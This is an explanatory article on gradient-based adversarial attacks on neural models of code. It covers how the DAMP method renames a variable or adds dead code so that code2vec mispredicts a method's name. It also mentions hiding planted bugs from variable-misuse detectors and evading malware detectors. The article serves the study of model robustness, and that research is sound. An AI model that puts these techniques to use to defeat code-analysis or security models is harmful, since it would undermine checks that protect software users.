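# Gradient-guided adversarial edits to source code: changing a neural model's prediction without changing what the program does

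## How neural models read programs, and what an attack on them is

A model of code is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts something about it, such as a suitable name for a method or the variable that belongs in a gap. Small changes to the program's text can make such a model predict wrongly even when they don't change the program's behaviour. For example, code2vec, which predicts a method's name from its body, names a Java method that sorts an array of integers `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes` in all nine places and changed nothing else. The method still sorts its input, but code2vec now names it `contains` with a probability of 99.97%.

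The second version is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A wrong method name does little damage by itself, but Yefet and colleagues point to more serious uses, such as getting malware past a neural detector or raising a library's rank in neural code search. Their experiments cover only method naming and one bug-related task, so the malware and search cases were conjecture at the time. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) classifies such attacks as evasion. The attacker changes the input at prediction time without altering the training data or the model, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training.

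### From source text to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program must go through several conversions before the network can process it. The simplest method splits the text into tokens, the smallest units that mean something to a compiler. For example, the statement `x = 7;` becomes the four tokens `x`, `=`, `7` and `;`. Many models, including language models such as CodeBERT and GPT-4, process tokens in order, like the words of a sentence.

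code2vec takes a different route. A parser first turns the method into an abstract syntax tree, in which the leaves hold names, numbers and similar values, and each inner node stands for a construct such as an assignment or a loop. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, then connected pairs of leaves by the path that runs between them through the tree. For `x = 7;` this gives the triple

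```
⟨ x, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr), 7 ⟩
```

which records the two end values and the climb and descent between them. The method becomes an unordered collection of such triples, of which training uses at most 200 per method. The network turns each triple into a vector, takes a weighted average of the vectors, and compares that average with a stored vector for every label it can output. Renaming a variable therefore alters every triple that starts or ends at one of its occurrences.

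A graph can represent more of what a program does. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) kept the syntax tree and added edges to it. Some run from each token to the next. Others link a use of a variable to the places where the program may have last read or written it, or link an assigned variable to the variables on the right-hand side of the assignment. The network passes numbers along these edges for eight rounds, so that the vector at each node reflects its surroundings. The nodes still carry the text of the names, split into parts, so `classTypes` enters as `class` and `types`.

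Names thus reach the network by all of these routes. A Java compiler needs a local variable's name only to distinguish it from other variables, so any unused name would work as well. The model, however, uses the name as evidence of what the code is for. Alon and colleagues measured how much code2vec depends on names using the F1 score, which combines the share of words in the predicted method name that are correct with the share of words in the true name that the prediction includes. The full model scored 58.4, compared with 40.6 when the paths were hidden and 12.3 when the values at the leaves were hidden. Those values included keywords as well as names, so the drop somewhat overstates the role of variable names. Alon and colleagues also acknowledged that uninformative or adversarial variable names usually make the prediction less accurate.

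### Vocabulary, one-hot vector and embedding

code2vec has a vocabulary, which is a fixed, numbered list of the names and other leaf values that occurred in its training data. Each entry has an embedding, the vector of numbers by which the model represents it, and in code2vec this vector has 128 components. The embeddings together form a matrix with one row per entry. Training sets the numbers in it, starting from random values. The model treats every entry as a whole, so `newArray` and `oldArray` have separate rows, although they share most of their letters.

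Software normally fetches a name's row from the embedding table by its index, which is the name's position in the vocabulary. The row can also be fetched with a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen entry and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a toy vocabulary holds only `array`, `ttypes` and `count`, with the embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.8, −0.1) and (−0.5, 0.4). The one-hot vector for `array` is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each row by the matching entry and adding up the results gives (0.2, 0.9), the same row the index would fetch. The extra computation is unnecessary in ordinary use, but an attack depends on the one-hot vector.

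### The loss and two uses of its gradient

For a given program, the network outputs a probability for every label. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is. In code2vec, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The loss can also be calculated for a wrong label. In the sorting example, the model gave `sort` a probability of 98.54% before the renaming, which left at most 1.46% for `contains`. The loss for `contains`, using natural logarithms, was therefore at least 4.2. After the renaming, it was 0.0003. An attacker who wants the model to predict `contains` looks for an edit that lowers this loss.

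The gradient helps with the search. The derivative of the loss with respect to some number in the calculation is the rate at which the loss changes when that number rises very slightly and all the others stay put. The gradient is the list of these derivatives. Training and attack differ in which numbers they differentiate by:

```
training:   θ  ←  θ − η · ∂J(θ, x, y) / ∂θ
attack:     x  ←  x − η · ∂J(θ, x, y_bad) / ∂x
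```

Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights, x the input in numerical form, y the correct label, y_bad the label the attacker wants, and η a small step size. Training changes the weights to make the correct label likely for a given program, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the program until the wrong label becomes likely. Both derivatives are computed by backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network. The derivative in the second line is called the input gradient.

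### Why a pixel can move a little and a name cannot

For images, the second line works almost as written. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. In their best-known example, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The effect is large because a network adds up many inputs. For a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, the shift changes the total by ε·m·n. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, for example, the total changes by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed. An attacker can also take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This gives better results than a single step, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural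 Networks* (2016).

No variable name lies 0.007 away from `array`. An attacker can change the embedding of `array` slightly, but the result will almost never match another row of the matrix, which it must do to correspond to a name. The attacker therefore has to jump to a different row. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the starting point, so its estimate of the jump's effect may be wrong. The new name is also visible to anyone who reads the code.

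A further problem is that the loss has no useful derivative with respect to the index. Suppose `array` is entry 4,217. The derivative would describe how the loss changes as the index moves towards, say, 4,217.001, but no such entry exists, so the derivative is undefined. Rounding to the nearest whole number would extend the lookup to fractional indices, but the loss would then be flat between jumps, with a derivative that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The order of the list doesn't help either, because entry 4,218 may have nothing in common with entry 4,217.

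The one-hot vector removes this obstacle. In the toy vocabulary, moving a tenth of the weight from `array` to `ttypes` turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0), and its product with the matrix moves smoothly from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.26, 0.80). No real program contains such a blend of two names, but the calculation still has a derivative there, with one number for each vocabulary entry. An attack can use those numbers to pick a real name.

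### The attack stated formally

Let M be the model and P a program it labels correctly, so that M(P) = y. The attacker chooses a different label y_bad and looks for a program P' that behaves the same as P but for which M(P') = y_bad. The new label is an error because the program's behaviour has not changed. If the attacker instead replaced the sorting code with code that searches an array, the model would be right to predict `contains`. Yefet and colleagues also require P' to resemble P and allow only a single edit. A limit on how much of the program may change is called the edit budget.

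A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label that the attacker chose. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model's prediction for the edited program, M(P'), differs from the correct label y, so it raises the loss for the correct label instead of lowering the loss for a chosen one. If the attacker wants `contains` and the model wrongly outputs `size`, a targeted attack has failed, but a non-targeted one would have succeeded. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that the two goals coincide when a classifier has only two classes. The difference is considerable for code2vec, which chooses among about 200,000 method names.

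Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit programs and observe the outputs. In an intermediate case, the attacker lacks the weights but prepares the edit using the gradients of a surrogate model. Yefet and colleagues count this case as white-box too, arguing that an attacker can train an imitation from the original model's outputs. Their results give this argument limited support, because they found no significant evidence that their adversarial examples transferred between different models trained on the same data.

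### Renaming and dead code

Many edits preserve a program's behaviour, but most require some proof that they do. For example, swapping two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other, and checking this can require deep analysis of the program. Yefet and colleagues therefore used only two kinds of edit, both of which need almost no analysis.

One edit is to rename a local variable. Code outside the method cannot refer to the variable by name, so the attacker only needs to change all its occurrences inside the method together. These occurrences form a single site, a place where the attack may make an edit. The other edit is to add dead code, which has no effect on the program's result. An unused declaration such as `int upperhexdigits;` is enough, and the attacker chooses its name. Yefet and colleagues describe both edits as safe without any semantic analysis, though their experiments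 did include a simple but necessary check that the new name did not collide with an existing one.

An attacker also has far more choice when renaming variables in code than when replacing words in prose. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier of film reviews by replacing one or two words, under rules meant to keep the sentence's meaning, and produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified reviews. A Java compiler does not check what a variable's name means, so `ttypes` is as valid as `array`.

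### History to 2019

Gradient-based attacks began with images, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify a picture. In 2017 Ebrahimi and colleagues brought the method to text. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to one-hot character vectors, which let them estimate the effect of every possible character swap from one forward and one backward pass. Attacks on code followed in 2019. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, used a tree search, without gradients, to find behaviour-preserving edits that cut the accuracy of two authorship classifiers from over 88% to 1%. Yefet and colleagues call their technique the first for targeted adversarial examples against models of code, but Quiring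 and colleagues had already imitated other developers' styles to induce false attributions, so the claim is safest if limited to gradient-based attacks.

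## Choosing one new variable name: the DAMP attack on code2vec

The name `ttypes` in the sorting example came from Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), which Yefet and colleagues presented in November 2020 at OOPSLA, a programming languages conference, about a year after first releasing the paper. An attacker gives DAMP a method that code2vec names correctly, one local variable in that method and, for a targeted attack, the label the model should output instead. DAMP computes the input gradient for the variable's name, uses it to rank possible replacements and shortlist a few, and runs the model on each renamed program. An attempt counts as a success only when the model's actual output changes as intended, so a poor gradient estimate can't produce a false success, though it can waste a trial.

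### One step of the attack

DAMP applies the input-gradient step to the one-hot vector of the variable's name. The non-targeted version uses the true label and reverses the sign:

```
targeted:       v' = v − η · ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)
non-targeted:   v' = v + η · ∇J(θ, c, y)
```

Here c is the program, v is the one-hot vector of the current name, η is the step size, and ∇J is the gradient with respect to v.

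The result v' has one number for every name in the vocabulary and is no longer one-hot. DAMP takes the name with the highest number (the argmax), renames the variable throughout the method, and checks the prediction. It is safer to treat the numbers as scores than as the distribution over names that Yefet and colleagues describe, because the step doesn't keep them positive or make them add up to one.

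The structure of code2vec makes it possible to work out what each version aims for. Let m be the averaged vector that code2vec computes for the method, and t the stored vector of a label. The label's score is the dot product of the two, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p. For any chosen label, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is then

```
∂J/∂m = (sum over all labels of p_label · t_label) − t_chosen
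```

In the sorting example, the model assigns nearly all the probability to `sort`. If the chosen label is `contains`, the derivative is therefore close to t_sort − t_contains, and a descent step moves m away from the vector for `sort` and towards the one for `contains`. In the non-targeted version, the chosen label is `sort` itself, so the two terms almost cancel, leaving 0.0146 times the difference between the average vector of the other labels and t_sort. The gradient for the non-targeted attack is therefore small when the model is confident, but it still ranks the names.

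### A score for every name

Backpropagation carries this derivative from m down to the names. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row e_w for each name w. Suppose the variable occurs in n places, and let g₁ to gₙ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding that the model uses at each place. All n places draw on the same one-hot vector, because a renaming must change them together. The chain rule therefore adds up their contributions:

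```
∇J = E·g₁ + E·g₂ + … + E·gₙ = E·g,     where g = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
```

The entry for name w in this gradient is the dot product e_w · g. Replacing the old name a by w lowers the one-hot vector's entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for w from 0 to 1. The gradient's prediction for the resulting change in loss is the first-order score:

```
ΔJ(a → w) ≈ e_w · g − e_a · g = (e_w − e_a) · g
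```

The term e_a · g is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which name ranks first. A targeted attacker wants the lowest e_w · g, while a non-targeted attacker, who uses the loss for the true label, wants the highest.

The calculation takes little computation. One forward and one backward pass produce g, and scoring each name then takes one dot product. The code that Yefet and colleagues released limits the attack to 100,000 names out of about 1.3 million tokens, although the paper allows any name in the model's vocabulary. With embeddings of 128 numbers, scoring 100,000 names takes 12.8 million multiplications, whereas measuring the loss for each name directly would take 100,000 runs of the network.

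### A worked example

In a new toy example, the vocabulary has four names and each embedding has two numbers. The variable is currently called `array`, the attack is targeted, and the summed gradient g is (0.5, −0.8).

| Name | Embedding | Dot product with g | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` (current) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| `ttypes` | (−1, 2) | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| `key` | (0, −1) | 0.8 | +0.3 |
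| `items` | (2, 1) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The best choice is `ttypes`, with a predicted change of −2.6. If the loss for the target label were 4.2 before the renaming, the predicted loss would be 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. From a starting loss of 2, the predicted loss would be −0.6, which is impossible because this loss cannot be negative. The attacker can therefore use the score to rank the names, but still has to run the model to learn the actual loss.

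Summing the gradients over all occurrences of a variable can change which replacement name is best. Suppose that `array` occurs twice, with gradients (0.9, −0.2) and (−0.4, −0.6), which add up to the g above. If an attacker could change only the second occurrence, `items` would be the best replacement, with a predicted change in loss of −1.0 against −0.4 for `ttypes`. But at the first occurrence, `items` would raise the loss by 0.7, while `ttypes` would lower it by 2.2. A Java variable can't have two names, so the attacker must choose the name with the lowest total predicted change, which is `ttypes`.

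Whether the argmax actually selects `ttypes` depends on the step size. After the targeted step, the entries of v' are

```
array:  1 − 0.5η       ttypes:  2.1η       key:  −0.8η       items:  −0.2η
```

The old name starts with a lead of 1, and `ttypes` overtakes it only when 2.1η exceeds 1 − 0.5η, which requires η to be greater than 1/2.6, or about 0.385. In general, η must exceed 1 divided by the predicted reduction in loss. Yefet and colleagues mention 0.001 as an example of a learning rate for training. At that rate, the old name would stay ahead unless another name had a predicted reduction of more than 1,000. A non-targeted attack on a confident model has a small gradient, which raises the threshold further. An attacker can avoid the problem by excluding the old name, after which η no longer affects the order of the others.

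### Why the nearest embedding can be the wrong choice

Another way to turn a gradient into a name is to shift the current name's embedding and then choose the name whose embedding is closest to the result. *TextBugger* (2018), a study of attacks on text classifiers, includes a baseline that shifts embeddings according to the sign of the gradient, as in the fast attack on images, and replaces each result with its nearest neighbour.

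In the toy example, a step against the gradient with η = 1 moves the embedding of `array` from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.8). The closest name is still `array`, at a distance of 0.94. The next closest are `items` at 1.51 and `key` at 1.87. `ttypes` has by far the best score but is the farthest away, at 1.92, so the attacker would choose `items` and expect a reduction of 0.3 instead of 2.6.

The algebra explains the difference. The name nearest to the shifted embedding is the one that minimises

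```
|e_w − e_a|² + 2η · (e_w − e_a) · g
```

The first term penalizes distance from the old name, and the second is the first-order score multiplied by 2η. As η grows, the penalty matters less. In the example, `ttypes` becomes the nearest name once η exceeds about 1.54.

The gradient describes the loss best near the starting point, which is a reason to prefer names close to the original. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) restricted replacements in translation attacks to the ten nearest neighbours of the original word, both to preserve meaning and to make the first-order assumption more likely to hold. DAMP has no such restriction. Yefet and colleagues argue that differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector gives the best discrete value for following the gradient directly. The selected name is the best one under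 the linear estimate, but it may not produce the lowest actual loss.

They also say that the one-hot vector distinguishes DAMP from attacks that differentiate with respect to the embedding. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the one-hot gradient is E·g, as derived above, and anyone who has the embedding gradient g and the embedding matrix E can compute it. The choice of name differs only if the attacker then looks for a nearby embedding instead of the lowest dot product.

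### The same rule in attacks on text

HotFlip had already used this score for characters and words. Ebrahimi and colleagues represented a swap from a to b as a vector with −1 at a and 1 at b, and estimated the swap's effect as the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. These entries are e_b · g and e_a · g, so the estimate equals (e_b − e_a) · g. Michel and colleagues used this form and found it fast enough to compute during training. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) drops the constant term for the old word, as above. Because the estimate is imperfect, the paper's attack computes the true loss for the 50 best candidates at each position and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

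Yefet and colleagues acknowledge HotFlip, but they write that such techniques for text allow only non-targeted attacks. However, the formula works with any differentiable loss, including the loss for a label the attacker chooses. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had applied it to targeted attacks on text two months before the first version of the DAMP paper. One of their attacks was on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of the "follows" cases as contradictions.

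DAMP's main contribution is therefore how it adapts the rule to programs. It treats all occurrences of a variable as one site and renames them together, so the program stays valid and one edit can change the model's input in several places. In a sentence, by contrast, an attacker can usually replace one occurrence of a word without changing the others.

### Searching beyond the first choice

A single step doesn't always find a working name, so DAMP embeds it in a breadth-first search. The width of the search is the number of names it takes from each gradient, and the depth is the number of rounds:

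```
names = [current name]
repeat at most DEPTH times:
    next = []
    for each name in names:
        give the variable this name and compute the gradient
        add the WIDTH best-scoring new names to next
    for each name in next:
        give the variable this name and run the model
        if the prediction has changed as intended: stop, success
    names = next
stop, failure
```

For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both values to 2. In the first round, the attack computes one gradient and tests two names. If both fail, it computes a gradient at each of them and tests up to four more. It therefore needs at most six tests and three gradients per variable. Yefet and colleagues report that a whole search takes a few seconds at most.

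The second round helps because the loss isn't a linear function of the name's embedding. If it were, the second round would rank the vocabulary in the same order as the first. In code2vec, a new name changes both the vectors of the triples that contain it and the weights the model uses to average them, so the gradient at `ttypes` differs from the gradient at `array` and can produce a different ranking.

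DAMP keeps changing the name of the same variable, so the final program differs from the original only in that name, and extra rounds don't use more of the edit budget. In HotFlip's search, each step changes another character, so a search of r steps can leave r changes in the text.

The dead-code attack uses the same procedure. DAMP adds an unused declaration with a random name to the end of the method, then renames this new variable. The position was arbitrary, and other positions worked about as well in preliminary experiments. The existing code is unchanged, which may make the attack harder to notice, but the new name occurs only once.

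Neither version is guaranteed to succeed. Yefet and colleagues note that a neural network's loss isn't convex, so gradient steps may not reach its lowest value. For some methods and targets, there may also be no single name that produces the desired label. When the search fails, we can't tell which is the reason, because it has tested only six names out of 100,000 or more.

### How the experiment was set up

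Yefet and colleagues attacked a trained code2vec model that they obtained from its developers, one of whom, Uri Alon, also worked on DAMP. The programs came from Java-large, which contains more than 16 million methods from 9,500 popular Java projects on GitHub. The dataset is split by project, with 9,000 for training, 200 for validation and 300 for testing, so the attacked methods came from projects the model was not trained on.

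They removed methods without local variables or arguments, because these have nothing to rename. They also kept only the test methods that code2vec named correctly, so the model's accuracy before the attack was 100% by construction. The results below are percentages of these methods, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed on Java code in general, where code2vec makes many mistakes without any attacker.

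The targeted attacks used ten labels drawn at random from those that occurred at least 10,000 times in the training data, such as `size`, `add` and `run`. The experiment therefore did not test the rarer labels that make up most of the roughly 200,000 names code2vec can output.

The paper reports robustness, the percentage of methods for which the attack failed to change the prediction as intended. In the targeted tests, a switch to a wrong label other than the target therefore counts as a failed attack. The attack success rate is 100 minus the robustness percentage.

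Three simpler attacks served as baselines, each with the same number of trials as DAMP. RandomVar, used for non-targeted attacks, picks random names from the vocabulary. CopyTarget renames the variable to the target label, such as `size`, and then tries the names closest to that label in the embedding space. TFIDF chooses names by counting words in the training data.

### Forcing any wrong name

In the non-targeted attack, DAMP changed code2vec's prediction for 94% of the methods by renaming one variable, leaving a robustness of 6.00%. Inserting dead code changed the prediction for about 78%, leaving a robustness of 21.83%, although another table in the paper lists robustness to the same attack as 22.83%.

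| Non-targeted robustness of code2vec | Renaming | Dead code |
|---|---|---|
| RandomVar | 34.10% | 54.90% |
| TFIDF | 53.53% | 84.00% |
| DAMP | 6.00% | 21.83% |

Renaming a variable using a handful of random names was enough to change a correct prediction for about 66% of the methods. When the random name belonged to an unused variable, the rate was still 45%, even though every existing line of the method stayed the same. Using the gradient raises the success rate by 28 percentage points for renaming and by 33 for dead code. Much of DAMP's success in this setting therefore comes from the fragility of code2vec, which an attacker can exploit without access to its weights.

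Yefet and colleagues suggest that renaming a variable works better than adding dead code because it changes the input in several places, whereas an unused declaration affects only a small part of it. This fits how code2vec averages its triples, since renaming alters existing triples, while a new declaration only adds those that connect it to the rest of the method. No experiment in the paper tests this hypothesis by varying how many times the variable occurs.

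DAMP's success also depends on the model's design. It was much less successful against two graph networks, which process names letter by letter and select from only a few variables.

### Forcing a chosen name

Targeted attacks are harder, and their success depends heavily on the target label. The table below shows success rates calculated from the robustness figures of Yefet and colleagues, with labels ordered by DAMP's success rate for renaming. The last row is the plain average over the ten labels.

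| Target label | Renaming: DAMP | Renaming: TFIDF | Renaming: CopyTarget | Dead code: DAMP | Dead code: TFIDF | Dead code: CopyTarget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 89.6% | 91.0% | 27.2% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 0.2% |
| `init` | 51.6% | 25.7% | 15.5% | 12.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| `run` | 48.5% | 59.1% | 4.9% | 22.4% | 37.1% | 0.6% |
| `load` | 44.4% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 13.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| `remove` | 36.9% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
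| `add` | 31.4% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| `value` | 23.3% | 28.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| `size` | 21.7% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| `isEmpty` | 21.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| `clear` | 17.2% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Mean | 38.5% | 28.2% | 10.6% | 17.2% | 12.4% | 0.7% |

The abstract of the DAMP paper gives a targeted success rate of "up to 89%". This is the result for `mergeFrom`, the best of the ten labels. The second-best result was 51.6%. The average over all ten is 38.5% for renaming and 17.2% for dead code. Without `mergeFrom`, the averages fall to 32.9% and 10.5%. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a systematic review, omits "up to" and gives DAMP's success rate in targeted attacks as 89%.

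An average success rate of 38.5% is still high for an attack that may change only one name and must produce one particular label out of about 200,000. Yefet and colleagues found it intriguing that such a restricted edit succeeded so often. But the success rate depends heavily on which label the attacker needs. Dead code can produce `mergeFrom` in three out of four methods, for example, while it can produce `value` in fewer than one in fifty.

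In the published examples, code2vec sometimes assigns a very high probability to a wrong method name. Renaming `array` to `mstyleids` in the sorting method makes code2vec predict `get` with a probability of 99.99%, and renaming `array` to `possiblematches` makes it predict `indexOf` with 86.99%. Its predictions are less certain for a method that counts how often a string occurs in a list. Code2vec predicts the correct name, `count`, with only 42.77%, and renaming the list to `orderedlist` changes the prediction to `sort` with 51.55%. However, renaming the searched string in the same method from `target` to `thisentry` changes the prediction to `contains` with 99.99%.

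Some of these names make sense to a human reader, since an ordered list relates to sorting and possible matches relate to finding an index. Others, such as `ttypes` for `contains` or `mstyleids` for `get`, have no obvious connection to the label. The authors selected these examples to illustrate the attack, so they can't show how common each kind is.

### What a word count achieved

TFIDF needs neither gradients nor access to the model. For each variable name v and label y, it computes the share of the name's occurrences in the training data that fall in methods with that label:

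```
score(y, v) = (occurrences of v in methods called y) / (all occurrences of v)
```

Suppose one name occurs 40 times in the training data, 36 of them in methods called `run`, so its score for `run` is 0.9. Another name occurs 10,000 times, 3,000 of them in such methods, so its score is 0.3. TFIDF would try the first name before the second, because its presence is stronger evidence for `run`.

This simple count, TFIDF, beat DAMP on four of the ten labels for renaming (`mergeFrom`, `run`, `value` and `size`) and on two for dead code (`run` and `value`). Yefet and colleagues describe the differences as usually small, and they are except on `run`, where TFIDF was ahead by 10.6 percentage points for renaming and 14.8 for dead code. TFIDF also did slightly better than DAMP's headline success rate of 89%, which was for renaming on `mergeFrom`.

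These results also show that DAMP's figures understate how vulnerable the model is. For at least 10.6% of the methods, TFIDF found a name that made the model predict `run` where DAMP had found none. The table counts the model as robust on these methods, even though a single renaming changes its prediction. DAMP missed each name either because the first-order score ranked it too low to be among the few that DAMP tested, or because it was outside the vocabulary that DAMP searched.

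TFIDF often succeeds even though its list of names depends only on the target label and is the same whether the method sorts an array or opens a file. This means code2vec must be relying on an association between name and label that is strong enough to override the rest of the code. For `mergeFrom`, the association likely comes from the training data. Google's Protocol Buffers compiler writes methods with this name into the Java classes it generates, and these methods tend to repeat the same variable names.

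Alon and colleagues had given a more general reason why the model depends on names. They trained it on popular open-source projects, where developers usually choose variable names well, so names were a reliable clue to a method's purpose. The model could not learn from such data how to handle misleading names.

For the other labels, counting was much less effective. TFIDF produced `isEmpty` in 1.9% of methods, while DAMP did so in 21.0%. One possible reason is that the ratio favours rare names. A name that occurs once in the training data, in a method called `isEmpty`, gets the highest score, 1, even though training has barely adjusted its embedding. DAMP uses the embeddings and the method under attack, so it can find names that influence the model for reasons the counts don't capture. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) later found that frequent tokens tend to have longer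 embedding vectors, and used this to build a gradient-free attack based on a different statistic.

The attack evidently doesn't work just by getting code2vec to copy a variable's name into its prediction. When CopyTarget named a variable `size`, the model predicted `size` in only 0.5% of methods, compared with 21.7% when DAMP chose the name. A variable called `size` can appear in many kinds of method, so its presence is probably weak evidence that the method itself is called `size`.

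Other studies also suggest that code2vec and later models rely heavily on names. *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (2020) gives two cases in which renaming a variable led code2vec to a completely wrong prediction, with more confidence than it had in the original. *Which Features are Learned by CodeBert* (2023) found that replacing variable and method names greatly reduced the performance of CodeBERT, a later language model for code, on code search and the detection of duplicated code. On average, meaningful but unsuitable names reduced performance more than random strings did, which suggests that the new names misled the model, beyond the effect of removing the old ones.

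### One declaration that works in several methods

DAMP looks for a name that works in one particular method, but a few of its edits also work elsewhere. Yefet and colleagues found that adding the line

```
int introsorter = 0;
```

to several different methods made code2vec predict `sort` for each of them with a probability of 100%. One of these methods reverses an array, and the model had named it `reverseArray` with 77.34%. Another searches for an element and returns its position, which the model had recognised as `indexOf` with 86.99%. Neither sorts anything. Introsort is the name of a sorting algorithm, so the variable probably occurred mostly in sorting code in the training data.

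Yefet and colleagues compare the line to an adversarial patch, a small image that makes a classifier output the same label whatever picture it appears in. An attacker who has such a line can paste it into new code without needing the model or its gradients. However, the authors report that their adversarial examples transferred from one method to another in only a few cases.

That finding applies to names that DAMP chose for a single method. An attacker who wants a reusable edit can search for one directly. Wallace and colleagues did this for text by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that the first-order score favoured words that worked on many of them. The DAMP paper contains no such experiment for code.

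Its TFIDF results nevertheless suggest that reusable declarations are less rare for some labels. The word count gives the same short list of names for every method, and inserting a name from this list as dead code produced the prediction `mergeFrom` in 70.7% of methods. With six names on the list, the most DAMP could test, at least one name must have worked by itself in more than 11% of methods. For `run`, where the success rate was 37.1%, the same reasoning gives at least 6%.

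## Choosing a name letter by letter: the attack on variable-misuse models

code2vec recognises only the names in its vocabulary, so DAMP had to pick its replacements from that list. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two models that read names letter by letter, which allows an attacker to invent new names. Both models, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, are graph neural networks for C# code. Their task is to decide which variable belongs at a given place in a program.

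### The variable-misuse task

Programmers sometimes use the wrong variable, for example after copying a line and forgetting to change it. Allamanis and colleagues found such a mistake in RavenDB, an open-source database. A test fetched two objects, `clazz` and `first`, and should have checked that both existed, but it checked `clazz` twice. The compiler accepted this because both variables had a suitable type.

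Allamanis and colleagues turned the problem into a prediction task called variable misuse. They hid one use of a variable and had the model choose among all the variables that would compile there. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the programmer wrote. On code from 29 C# projects, their GGNN was correct 85.5% of the time when other files from the same project were in the training data, and 78.2% when the project was new to the model. For familiar projects, accuracy fell from 91.6% with two candidates to 78.6% with five.

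The same model can flag possible bugs by comparing the variable it predicts with the one in the code. Allamanis and colleagues reviewed a sample of the places where the model most confidently predicted a different variable, and found three bugs in RavenDB and three in Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler.

The model's input omits the variable at the blank, so its prediction is the same whether that variable is right or wrong. An attacker who has planted a bug can therefore hide it by making the model predict the planted variable. This requires a targeted attack, because any other wrong prediction would differ from the code and trigger a warning.

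In later versions of the task, the model must also find the mistake. *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) uses Python code with an artificial misuse in half of the examples. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) describes a version in which the model points to the faulty variable and a correct one, or reports that there is no bug. To hide a bug from such a model, an attacker would only need to make it report no bug. Yefet and colleagues attacked the original version, in which the model is given the location.

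### How the two networks pass messages

A graph neural network represents each element of the program, such as a variable's occurrence or an assignment, as a node with its own vector. In each round, every node sends a message to its neighbours, which use the messages they receive to update their own vectors. To fill the blank, the network adds one node for the blank and one for each candidate variable, which it connects as if the program used that variable there. After the last round, it scores each candidate using the candidate's vector and the blank's vector, and selects the candidate with the highest score.

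GGNN stands for gated graph neural network. Brockschmidt (2019), in *GNN-FiLM*, proposed a network that computes the messages differently:

```
GGNN:       message from u to v  =  W · h_u
GNN-FiLM:   message from u to v  =  γ_v ⊙ (W · h_u) + β_v
```

Here h_u is the sender's vector, and each type of edge has its own learned matrix W. GNN-FiLM computes the vectors γ_v and β_v from the receiver's vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. Suppose W · h_u is (3, −2). In GGNN, every neighbour along that type of edge receives (3, −2). In GNN-FiLM, if β_v is zero, a receiver with γ_v = (1, 0) gets (3, 0), and one with γ_v = (0, 0) gets (0, 0). GNN-FiLM can therefore learn to ignore certain edges, depending on the receiver.

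GGNN also uses the receiver's vector, but only after adding up all incoming messages. A gated unit then controls how much their sum changes that vector. The unit can't suppress the messages from one type of edge separately, as GNN-FiLM can.

Information travels one edge per round, so after six rounds a variable's name can affect only elements within six edges of it. If the gap and all the candidates are farther away than that, the gradient for the name is exactly zero and renaming the variable cannot change the prediction.

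### From a list of names to a string of letters

The original GGNN splits names into words, but the version that Yefet and colleagues attacked processes them letter by letter. It also uses six rounds of message passing, and in both respects it matches a re-implementation that Brockschmidt released alongside GNN-FiLM. In this version, a small convolutional network turns each name into a vector by detecting patterns in neighbouring letters.

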